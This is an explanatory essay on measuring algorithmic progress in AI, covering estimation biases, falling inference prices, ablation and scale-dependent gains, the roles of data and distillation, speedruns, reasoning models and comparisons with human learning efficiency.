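Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, but most fitted formulas assume that all developers are equally efficient at a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that ignoring such differences can make the resulting estimates of progress too high or too low.

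In the earlier example, ten times more compute is worth 10 points and software adds 5 points a year. Suppose compute also grows tenfold each year, so that scores rise by 15 points a year. The true software gain is 3.2× a year, but the fit can miss it in two ways:

- Developers with ten times more compute may also have better methods, worth another 5 points. Among models from the same year, ten times more compute then seems to be worth 15 points. That accounts for the whole yearly rise, so the fit finds no software progress.
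- Developers with ten times more compute may have worse methods, costing them 5 points. Ten times more compute then seems to be worth only 5 points. The other 10 points of the yearly rise go to software and look like two tenfold increases in compute, so the fit gives 100× a year.

Published rates are too low if laboratories with better methods use more compute, and too high if they use less. The first seems plausible, since skilled teams attract money, but better methods can also let a laboratory stay ahead with less compute. In Whitfill's simulations of data efficiency, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and at 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5).

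Whitfill found some evidence that the 2024 estimate for language models is too high. The scaling law's exponent for data, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the methods fixed, but only about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too high. Correcting for that would reduce the estimate from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×.

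This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The formula used for the experiments includes the unavoidable loss, E, which Ho and colleagues mostly left out. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss of a very large model from 2.28 to 2.01. A formula without E would match that fall with an exponent of only about 0.05, even if the data contained no bias. Ho and colleagues report that adding E hardly changes their halving time. Whitfill also calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate. The bias could still be large, but its size and direction are unknown.

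### The falling price of inference

The cost of running a model can fall without any change in the cost of training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, which matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. They estimated how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

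| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | 90% interval | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after hardware gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | Too little data | Too little data |

Prices also depend on profit margins. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used open-weight models to estimate the software gain. They assumed that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing the 4.6× yearly fall in price by 1.43 gave them a software gain of 3.2× a year.

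Hardware may account for more of the improvement. Inference capacity per unit of peak compute rose 1.8-fold in the year to mid-2026, and peak performance per dollar rises 49% a year. Together, these would make hardware gains about 2.7× a year and leave only 1.7× for software. The software figure is probably too low for 2024 and 2025, because operators were only starting to install Blackwell chips for much of that time.

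Price declines vary widely between models. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7×. Among all open-weight models, including those that set no record, prices at a given score fell 1.2× a year, which is less than better hardware alone should have achieved. The 5× to 10× figure therefore applies to users who switch to the best-value model each time a new one appears.

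The total cost of running these benchmarks on a typical new model, however, stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and write more before they answer.

The newest estimate of software progress relies mainly on these prices. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks how much research AI systems could do on a fixed number of chips, which depends on the cost of inference. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the 3.2× estimate from GPQA Diamond and splits the rest equally among the 2.7× estimate for language models, the 2.5× estimate for image networks, and a 1.1× estimate that leaves out scale-dependent gains. The result is 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. It only combines older measurements, and without the lowest of them it would be about 3×.

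### Which rate suits which forecast?

| Question | Suitable rate per year |
| --- | --- |
| How soon could a smaller developer match today's best models? | About 20× (2× to 200×) |
| How much does software add to the training compute of frontier models? | About 3× for pre-training, or 10× (2× to 50×) with post-training |
| How quickly will answers of a given quality get cheaper? | 5× to 10× |
| How much more work of a given quality could the same chips do? | About 2.5× to 3× (1.5× to 7.5×) |

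Applying a catch-up rate to the frontier can greatly overstate progress. For example, multiplying a catch-up rate of 60× a year by 5× annual growth in training compute would give 300× annual growth in effective compute. Much of that apparent progress would come from followers copying the leaders, which doesn't help the leaders move ahead.

The catch-up rate is the relevant rate for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of 3× to 60× a year and warns that governments would have to keep lowering such thresholds as dangerous models took less compute to train. Eventually, developers could train them on small clusters that nobody monitors. The compute needed to match a given model would fall 100-fold in 4.2 years at 3× a year, 1.5 years at 20×, and 1.1 years at 60×. The difference between 3× and 20× therefore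 matters much more for planning such laws than the difference between 20× and 60×.

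## Did the efficiency gains come from better methods, better data or more compute?

All three contributed, but their shares depend on how researchers measure ability and on the size of the training run. When ability is measured by how well models predict text, most of the efficiency gain since 2012 seems to come from two changes in method that save more compute as training runs grow. Larger training runs therefore account for much of what earlier studies credited to new ideas. In a controlled experiment that used benchmark scores instead, better data contributed about three times as much as better methods. Both findings come from models far smaller than frontier models.

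### Testing the improvements one by one

Most estimates of software progress compare finished models, so they can't show which changes produced the gain. Researchers can test individual changes with ablation experiments, in which they return one part of a modern model to its older version, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

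| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Adapting the size of each parameter's updates (AdamW) instead of using one size for all (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44× |
| Newer function between matrix multiplications | 1.17× |
| Newer schedule for the size of the updates | under 1.05× |

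These gains also overlap. Based on the separate tests, undoing four of the changes together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the reduction was only a factor of 1.33. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, while the measured gain was 7.9×. A likely reason is that the parts of a design work best together. An engine from the 1910s might work worse in a modern car than it did in its original car, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

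Some improvements are hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains measured in the small model gives about 76×. The 2024 trend study of language models implied a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

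### Gains that grow with compute

An ablation at one small scale can't detect gains that appear only at larger scales. The models in these tests were very weak, with a loss of 5.3, which is like choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, compared with around 2 for a good modern model.

The efficiency gain from a new method can depend on scale. As a toy example, suppose the part of the loss that more training can remove equals C^−0.04 for an old method and C^−0.05 for a new one, where C is compute in some unit. The two methods perform equally well at C = 1. When the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C^(0.04/0.05) = C^0.8, so it needs less compute by a factor of C/C^0.8 = C^0.2, which grows with C.

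| Compute used by the old method | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1× |
| 100 | 40 | 2.5× |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 6.3× |
| 1,000,000 | 63,000 | 16× |

Every 100-fold increase in compute makes the efficiency gain 2.5 times larger, even without new ideas. A study that compares models by release date would count this growth as steady software progress.

To look for this effect, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Reducible loss fell as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer, where C is training compute. With these exponents, the Transformer's compute advantage grows 3.6-fold for every 100-fold increase in the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

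A Transformer with the old versions of four parts had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain from later refinements as the same at every scale of compute. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, however, the difference in exponents would multiply that gain by about 1.6.

### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023.

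| Source of the gain | Gain | Share in log terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

On a log scale, which counts every doubling equally, two scale-dependent gains make up 88% of the total. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. The difference could come from data, from methods the experiments left out, or from errors in the fitted curves.

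The Chinchilla correction changed the recommended split of a training budget between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann's team found that parameters and training data should grow at about the same rate. With 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a model of 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget gives about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. The two rules nearly agree on small budgets but diverge as compute grows, so the correction helps more in larger training runs.

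The 3.7× figure is probably too high. It relies on the original Chinchilla constants, and with the corrected ones the gain at 10^22 FLOP is only about 2.2×. It also assumes that developers followed the older rule, but Gundlach and colleagues say this is unclear for many models. The rule would have given GPT-3 about 500 billion parameters for its compute budget, but OpenAI gave it 175 billion. At that size, GPT-3 used 1.6 to 3 times as much compute as a model of the best size would have needed to perform as well, depending on the constants. If OpenAI had followed the rule, it would have used 11 times as much.

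The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485× to 35,860×, even with the measured results at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. The estimate has also changed between versions. The abstract Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent gains made up most of the total gain in all of these variations.

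The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but almost no time doing the same for LSTMs, so better training settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. Redesigned recurrent networks have since performed about as well as Transformers of similar size, so the 352× gain is relative to an outdated design and doesn't show that only a Transformer could have achieved it.

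If these gains are real, a rate of software progress means little without a reference point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress by that second measure is zero.

### Does mixture-of-experts also depend on scale?

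A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can store more knowledge for the same amount of computation. The assumed gain of 2× comes from older comparisons. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher estimates, 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to about 12,000×, much closer to 22,000×. It would also increase the share of scale-dependent gains. But the two estimates differ by almost a factor of three, and the higher one is for the smaller budget, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

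### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, because loss is a poor way to compare them. A model trained on encyclopedia articles will predict encyclopedia articles well and forum posts badly, whatever its general ability. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that studies of compute and algorithms therefore overlook better data, the main cause of recent improvement.

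Millidge's main example is a pair of open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions resembling those in benchmarks. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling old, obscure forum posts, but nobody measures that. Developers also pay heavily for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training examples written by experts, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits to offering little detailed evidence, and proposes settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

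Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, ran such an experiment in September 2026, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on all 49 combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12× and the newer recipe gave 3.7×.

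The gains from better recipes and better data overlap, as they did in the ablations. Multiplying them gives 44×, but the newest recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair. That is an efficiency gain of 1.57× a year, about half the usual estimate for language models.

The lead of data over methods may shrink or disappear in larger models. A small model can store little, so it benefits greatly when developers remove poor text. A large model can store much more, and strict filtering can leave so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages many times. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering falls as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Some newer methods, by contrast, are mainly meant to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that is worth nothing in a small run. The results also depend on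 the benchmark. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes legal opinions, patents and code, did worse than the older web text, probably because the test questions are in ordinary English.

Most of the datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages. Better selection from a fixed stock of text has limited benefits, so further gains of this kind may depend on new sources, including AI-generated text.

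### Learning from a larger model

Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher), is a particularly powerful way to improve training data. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can supply the probability it assigns to every alternative, so the student learns more from each example. The teacher can also write new examples of the kind the student needs.

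An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% as much compute as training BERT, an apparent gain of more than 30×. As with Nvidia's Minitron, this figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, in this case BERT.

Gundlach and colleagues studied benchmark prices and attributed a roughly 3-fold yearly fall in inference costs to software. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this fall is also mainly due to distillation, because small models keep improving as the models they are distilled from improve. His explanation fits how companies develop their cheaper models, but the price data alone can't confirm it.

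### How GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

Byrnes divides software progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core method, such as the optimizer or mixture-of-experts. Apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes puts these at 10× or less since 2018.
- Techniques that let models handle long texts, whose value Byrnes could not estimate.
- Fitting the calculation to particular chips. This work never ends because the chips keep changing, but utilisation can't exceed 100%.
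- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes that add abilities rather than save compute, such as training models to follow instructions or use tools.

Byrnes warns against counting the third kind twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. Calling this a 1.5× software gain would be a mistake if the new chips' full capacity already counts as growth in compute.

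Byrnes checks these categories against the cost of matching GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. In a calculation quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, using eight H100s for 3.04 hours, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of 600 in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

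Byrnes guesses that the 600× gain breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better methods, 2.5× from fitting the work to the chips and 8× from better data. The hardware figure is easy to confirm, since an H100 has about 2.4 times the peak 16-bit speed of the TPU that OpenAI used and costs about $3 an hour instead of $8, which gives 6.3 times the peak speed per dollar.

Counting operations gives a rough check on the rest. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the code behind the cheap run, puts that run's training compute at about 4×10^19 FLOP. OpenAI never said how many passes GPT-2's training made over its dataset of roughly 10 billion tokens, and outside estimates range from about 10 to 100.

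| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | If GPT-2 read its data 10 times | If GPT-2 read its data 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 6× | 6× |
| Fewer operations (methods and data) | 40× | 24× | 48× |
| Higher utilisation | 2.5× | 4× | 2× |

Byrnes's guess is plausible because it falls between the two cases. It is harder to say how much of the 40× came from data and how much from methods. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by collecting more text of the same quality instead of repeating a small dataset many times. Gundlach estimates that better text, with the amount held fixed, improved efficiency by only 2× to 4×. If so, part of the 8× that Byrnes attributes to data came from knowing how to use data, which is closer to a better method.

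Data still matters in the latest results. Karpathy keeps a public record of the fastest times for training a model to match GPT-2. In early 2026, 8-bit arithmetic and larger batches cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76. Switching to an Nvidia dataset then cut it to 2.02 hours, which saved more time than the two earlier changes combined.

### What speedruns add

A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, fixes the data, so it tests almost only methods. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model on eight H100s until its loss falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

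METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from existing research or software, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas they invented. Most of the early progress therefore came from applying what researchers already knew. Simple or moderately difficult changes together contributed a factor of 21, including a 30% speedup from a single new software library. The best-known invention was Muon, an optimizer that developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2.

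The 31-fold gain came in under two years, but the contest started from a 2019 design, so the gain averages about 1.6× a year over the seven years to 2026. Gundlach notes that this nearly equals the 1.58× a year that the study with Fogelson implies at 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, because the study covers 2012 to 2023 and so includes the arrival of the Transformer, which the speedrun does not. Over the four years that both cover, the study implies a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.8×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at that size and that the study also missed some real improvements.

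Progress in the contest now takes a lot of work. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas to gain the last 0.6 seconds. The one that worked added 36 parameters, which let the model remove redundant information from the output of attention. Most of the others replaced a part that people had been tuning for months, and a new part rarely does better until it has been tuned too. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

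Some of the failures are weak evidence about larger models. Several of the optimizers the students tried need more than 1,500 steps before they start to help, and the whole run lasts about 1,440. The scale-dependent ideas that would matter most in a large training run can therefore fail in a small contest.

### Were reasoning models as important as the Transformer?

None of these experiments covers the training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates its value by comparing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which it assumes is the model o1 was built from. The method has three steps:

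1. Use OpenAI's earlier models to fit a curve that predicts a test score from pre-training compute.
2. Read off how much compute a model without reasoning would need to reach o1's score.
3. Divide that by the compute used for GPT-4o.

The gain on GPQA Diamond, a science test, is about 9×. Similar comparisons, including some between Anthropic's models, range from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The extra training probably used less than 20% more compute, so nearly all of the gain counts as a software gain.

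Epoch AI suggests that this may exceed the gain from the Transformer, at least on these tests. The comparison depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at 77× for 2017 compute budgets and 352× for 2023 budgets, both well above 10×. The two gains are also hard to compare because the Transformer's is measured by loss and the other by test scores.

Part of the gain from reasoning also requires extra compute for every answer. In the Anthropic comparison, about half of the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model write more before answering, which would be roughly 3× each. With long reasoning, the newer model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains were in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

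### Do the explanations add up?

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 trend study, accepts much of this criticism in a review for Epoch AI. Ho agrees that better data and scale-dependent methods were both important, and that earlier estimates, including Ho's own, were misleading about what caused the gains. But Ho doubts that either one explains all of the gains. The evidence for scale dependence comes mostly from one study with small models. Some trend studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models, which is hard to explain if distillation was the main cause. Scale dependence also can't explain why models kept improving in the year to February 2026, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason.

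Ho also points out that the faster estimates look strange over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, Ho's best guess for current progress, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

The measurements above suggest a much smaller gain for that period. Multiplying Byrnes's upper figure for methods, 10×, by the 12× for data gives 120×. If distillation added another 30×, as it did for DistilBERT, the total would be 3,600×. Over six years, these totals work out to 2.2× and 3.9× a year. That fits the older estimate of about 3× a year for pre-training, so a rate of 10× is plausible only if progress has sped up since reasoning models arrived. The calculation relies on small experiments. The result would be lower if the gains overlap, and higher if there are gains that appear only at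 large scale.

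## How much further could algorithms go?

People learn language from far less text than AI models do, and may need only a thousandth of the compute used in today's largest training runs. That suggests much better learning algorithms are possible, but the compute comparison could be off by two orders of magnitude in either direction. The best-known estimate of the remaining room for algorithmic improvement, 12 orders of magnitude, depends mostly on guesses about how far algorithms could surpass the brain. New training methods have cut the text that small models need by a factor of 4 to 13, but these methods use more compute.

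### The argument from human learning

The compute a person uses to learn is roughly the brain's speed multiplied by the time spent learning. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's speed is 10^15 FLOP/s, so 30 years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, takes about 10^24 FLOP. The first 18 years alone take about 6×10^23 FLOP.

Forethought's 2025 essay on physical limits compares this with 10^29 FLOP, its guess at the training compute for GPT-6, then a future model. The guess assumes that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 were only as capable as a person, people would be learning with five orders of magnitude less compute than the model.

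The essay then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, a range from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), because the brain is probably not the best possible learner. Part of the gain would come from more and better data. By Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with one parameter for each of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses should train on at least 2×10^15 tokens, while a child hears perhaps 10^8 words. People also spend little of their time on focused study. The rest would come from a better algorithm. Evolution is a blind process that was limited to living cells, and it produced people who differ a lot in ability, which suggests that the typical brain is not at a limit.

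Developers rarely publish how much compute their largest training runs use, but a rough figure is enough to update the calculation. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8×10^25 FLOP in 2024. If the largest runs have grown 5× a year since then, they would use about 2×10^27 FLOP in late 2026.

| Orders of magnitude | With the essay's 10^29 FLOP | With 2×10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between the largest run and human learning | 5 | 3.3 |
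| Room beyond the brain | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Total | 9 to 15 | 7.3 to 13.3 |

The midpoint falls from 12 to about 10, only because the essay started from a larger model. In both columns, most of the total comes from the second row, which has the weakest support. In a comment on *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson says the figures came from various people's guesses about the possible gains, which others then reviewed. Davidson agrees that a much wider range would be fair.

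Thirteen years of school take roughly 13,000 hours, about 7% of the waking hours in 30 years, so studying during every waking hour would add only about one order of magnitude. The remaining 3 to 9 orders of magnitude in the range would have to come from better teaching material and from algorithms that nobody has described.

### Is the comparison fair?

Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, implies that a person's learning takes between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. A training run of 2×10^27 FLOP uses 20 to 200,000 times as much, so people would be 1.3 to 5.3 orders of magnitude more efficient.

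A brain-like algorithm might also run badly on a GPU. A synapse receives a signal about once a second, so a chip imitating one brain would do only about one operation for each parameter it fetched from memory. At one byte per parameter, a B200 would perform about 8×10^12 FLOP/s, less than 0.2% of its 8-bit peak. AI training avoids this by processing millions of tokens at each step, but people learn from one moment at a time, and nobody knows whether their way of learning would still work in large batches.

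People and models also end up with different abilities. A frontier model covers more languages, sciences and programming tools than any person. If it took 1,000 people to match that breadth, the fair comparison would be with 1,000 lifetimes, or 10^27 FLOP, and most of the gap would disappear. But a person can learn a new job in weeks from a few examples, and a model that can't do this would need more than 2×10^27 FLOP to match people fully, which would widen the gap.

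Evolution probably supplied the brain with a compact learning procedure and some instincts rather than anything like a trained model, contrary to the common objection that it had already trained the brain before birth. The human genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have passed on. Its 3 billion letters carry two bits each, or about 750 MB, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. By comparison, the parameters of Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB. If developers found an equally good learning procedure, they could reuse it in every training run without repeating evolution's work.

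An algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain could take far more compute to discover than to run. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting AI with biological anchors estimated that evolution used about 10^41 FLOP, though researchers search much more cleverly than evolution did. The brain's existence was as much proof in 1960 as it is now that efficient learning is possible, but researchers could infer almost nothing from it about how to achieve such learning or how long that would take.

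### Learning from as few words as a child

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how close researchers have come to training language models on as little language as a child needs. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire language, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The difference is larger for recent models such as Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. That is about 100,000 times as many as the 100 million.

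The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models from several years. Trained on 10 million words, a model from before the contest scored 73%, the 2023 winner 80% and the 2024 winner 81%. With 100 million words, the 2024 winner reached 86%, and none of the later models in the comparison did better. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer of a group scores 96%.

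The models did worse on rarer constructions that linguists use to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. A small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. The models also saw their text several times, often ten.

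*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most effective entries changed the network or the training task. The 2024 winner, for example, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Making training more like a child's experience has not consistently helped. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children instead of, say, Wikipedia. Many entrants have tried presenting easy sentences before hard ones, with mixed results.

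The small gains since 2023 are some evidence that a more human-like algorithm is hard to find. But most entrants have little compute. Since 2025 the rules have also limited them to ten passes over the text, because extra passes had been helping teams with more hardware, and *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) keeps that limit.

Yann LeCun, whose team built the digit-reading network of 1989, has offered a different explanation for the gap, that children take in at least as much data as language models once vision is counted. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry very roughly 2 MB per second, so the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, compared with about 6×10^13 bytes in Llama 3's training text. However, blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't explain most of children's advantage in learning grammar.

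### Trading compute for data

Outside such contests, developers have a practical reason to make models learn more from each page. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows 3% a year while pre-training compute quadruples every year. They asked how good a model could get if it trained on a fixed set of 200 million tokens with as much compute as it could use.

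Repeating the text or enlarging the model helps at first, but eventually the model memorises its examples and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues made two main changes:

- **Stronger weight decay.** This setting pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which discourages memorising. The best value for large models was about 30 times the usual one.
- **Ensembles.** They trained several models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text, and then averaged the models' predictions. Each model makes partly different mistakes, so some of them cancel.

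| Method | Lowest loss | Text that standard training would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.3× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.2× |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The team's best measured results were 2.1× for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75× for an ensemble of five. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models was better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

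Running several models for every answer would take a lot of compute, so the team also distilled an ensemble of eight into a single model the size of one member. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. This kind of data efficiency therefore uses compute mostly during training.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) later went further in *q0*, training models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model every two passes, trained each new copy partly to imitate the previous one, and combined the copies with weights chosen on separate text. After 960 passes, their ensemble performed as well as a basic model trained on 12.9 times as much text. With 256 passes, an ordinary ensemble reached 10 times and their method reached 12, so nearly quadrupling the compute after that added little.

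A model of the same size would have needed about a 74th of q0's compute to make one pass over 12.9 times as much text. Using the extra compute to save text is worthwhile only if text has run out, and it lowers algorithmic efficiency.

The brain also seems to use more compute to learn from less data. It uses about 10^24 FLOP for 10^8 words, or 10^16 FLOP per word, although much of that goes to seeing and moving. Training Llama 3 70B took 4×10^11 FLOP per token, and q0 used about 10^13 for each distinct token. Part of people's advantage may therefore come from thinking longer about each thing they hear, which saves data but not compute.

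Other researchers are making these methods more reliable. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier recipes could make a model worse as its compute budget grew, because they kept settings such as weight decay fixed. Adjusting the settings to the model's size and number of passes, and adding ensembles, reduced perplexity (the effective number of equally likely next tokens) by 14%. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that hundreds of passes can be useful if the task varies, for example by hiding some tokens or having the model predict the text backwards. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) explains mathematically why ensembles help. Averaging the models' predictions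 removes much of the random variation between models that makes their errors grow late in training.

These experiments used between 100 million and 1.6 billion tokens, roughly 10,000 to 150,000 times fewer than Llama 3. Kim and colleagues predict that the gain stays about the same with more text, but it may still matter less at Llama 3's scale. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, giving Llama 3 70B five times as much text would lower its loss only from 1.93 to 1.92, because the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on are already plenty for a model of its size.

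The methods are probably more valuable where good text is scarce, as in mathematics. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the model trained on 73 billion tokens used older settings. Better settings and repeated passes alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, so they might have helped the larger run too.

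### Replacing the Transformer

A new network design could also save compute directly. The obvious target is attention, which takes so much arithmetic and memory on long texts.

Developers have mostly reduced these costs while keeping attention. Each layer of Llama 3 70B compares tokens in 64 ways. The original Transformer design would store separate data for each one, but Llama shares the data among groups of eight, which cuts the cache from 2.6 MB to 0.33 MB per token. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recounts that a 2019 version of this idea saved memory but made models worse, and that later versions recovered most of the lost quality.

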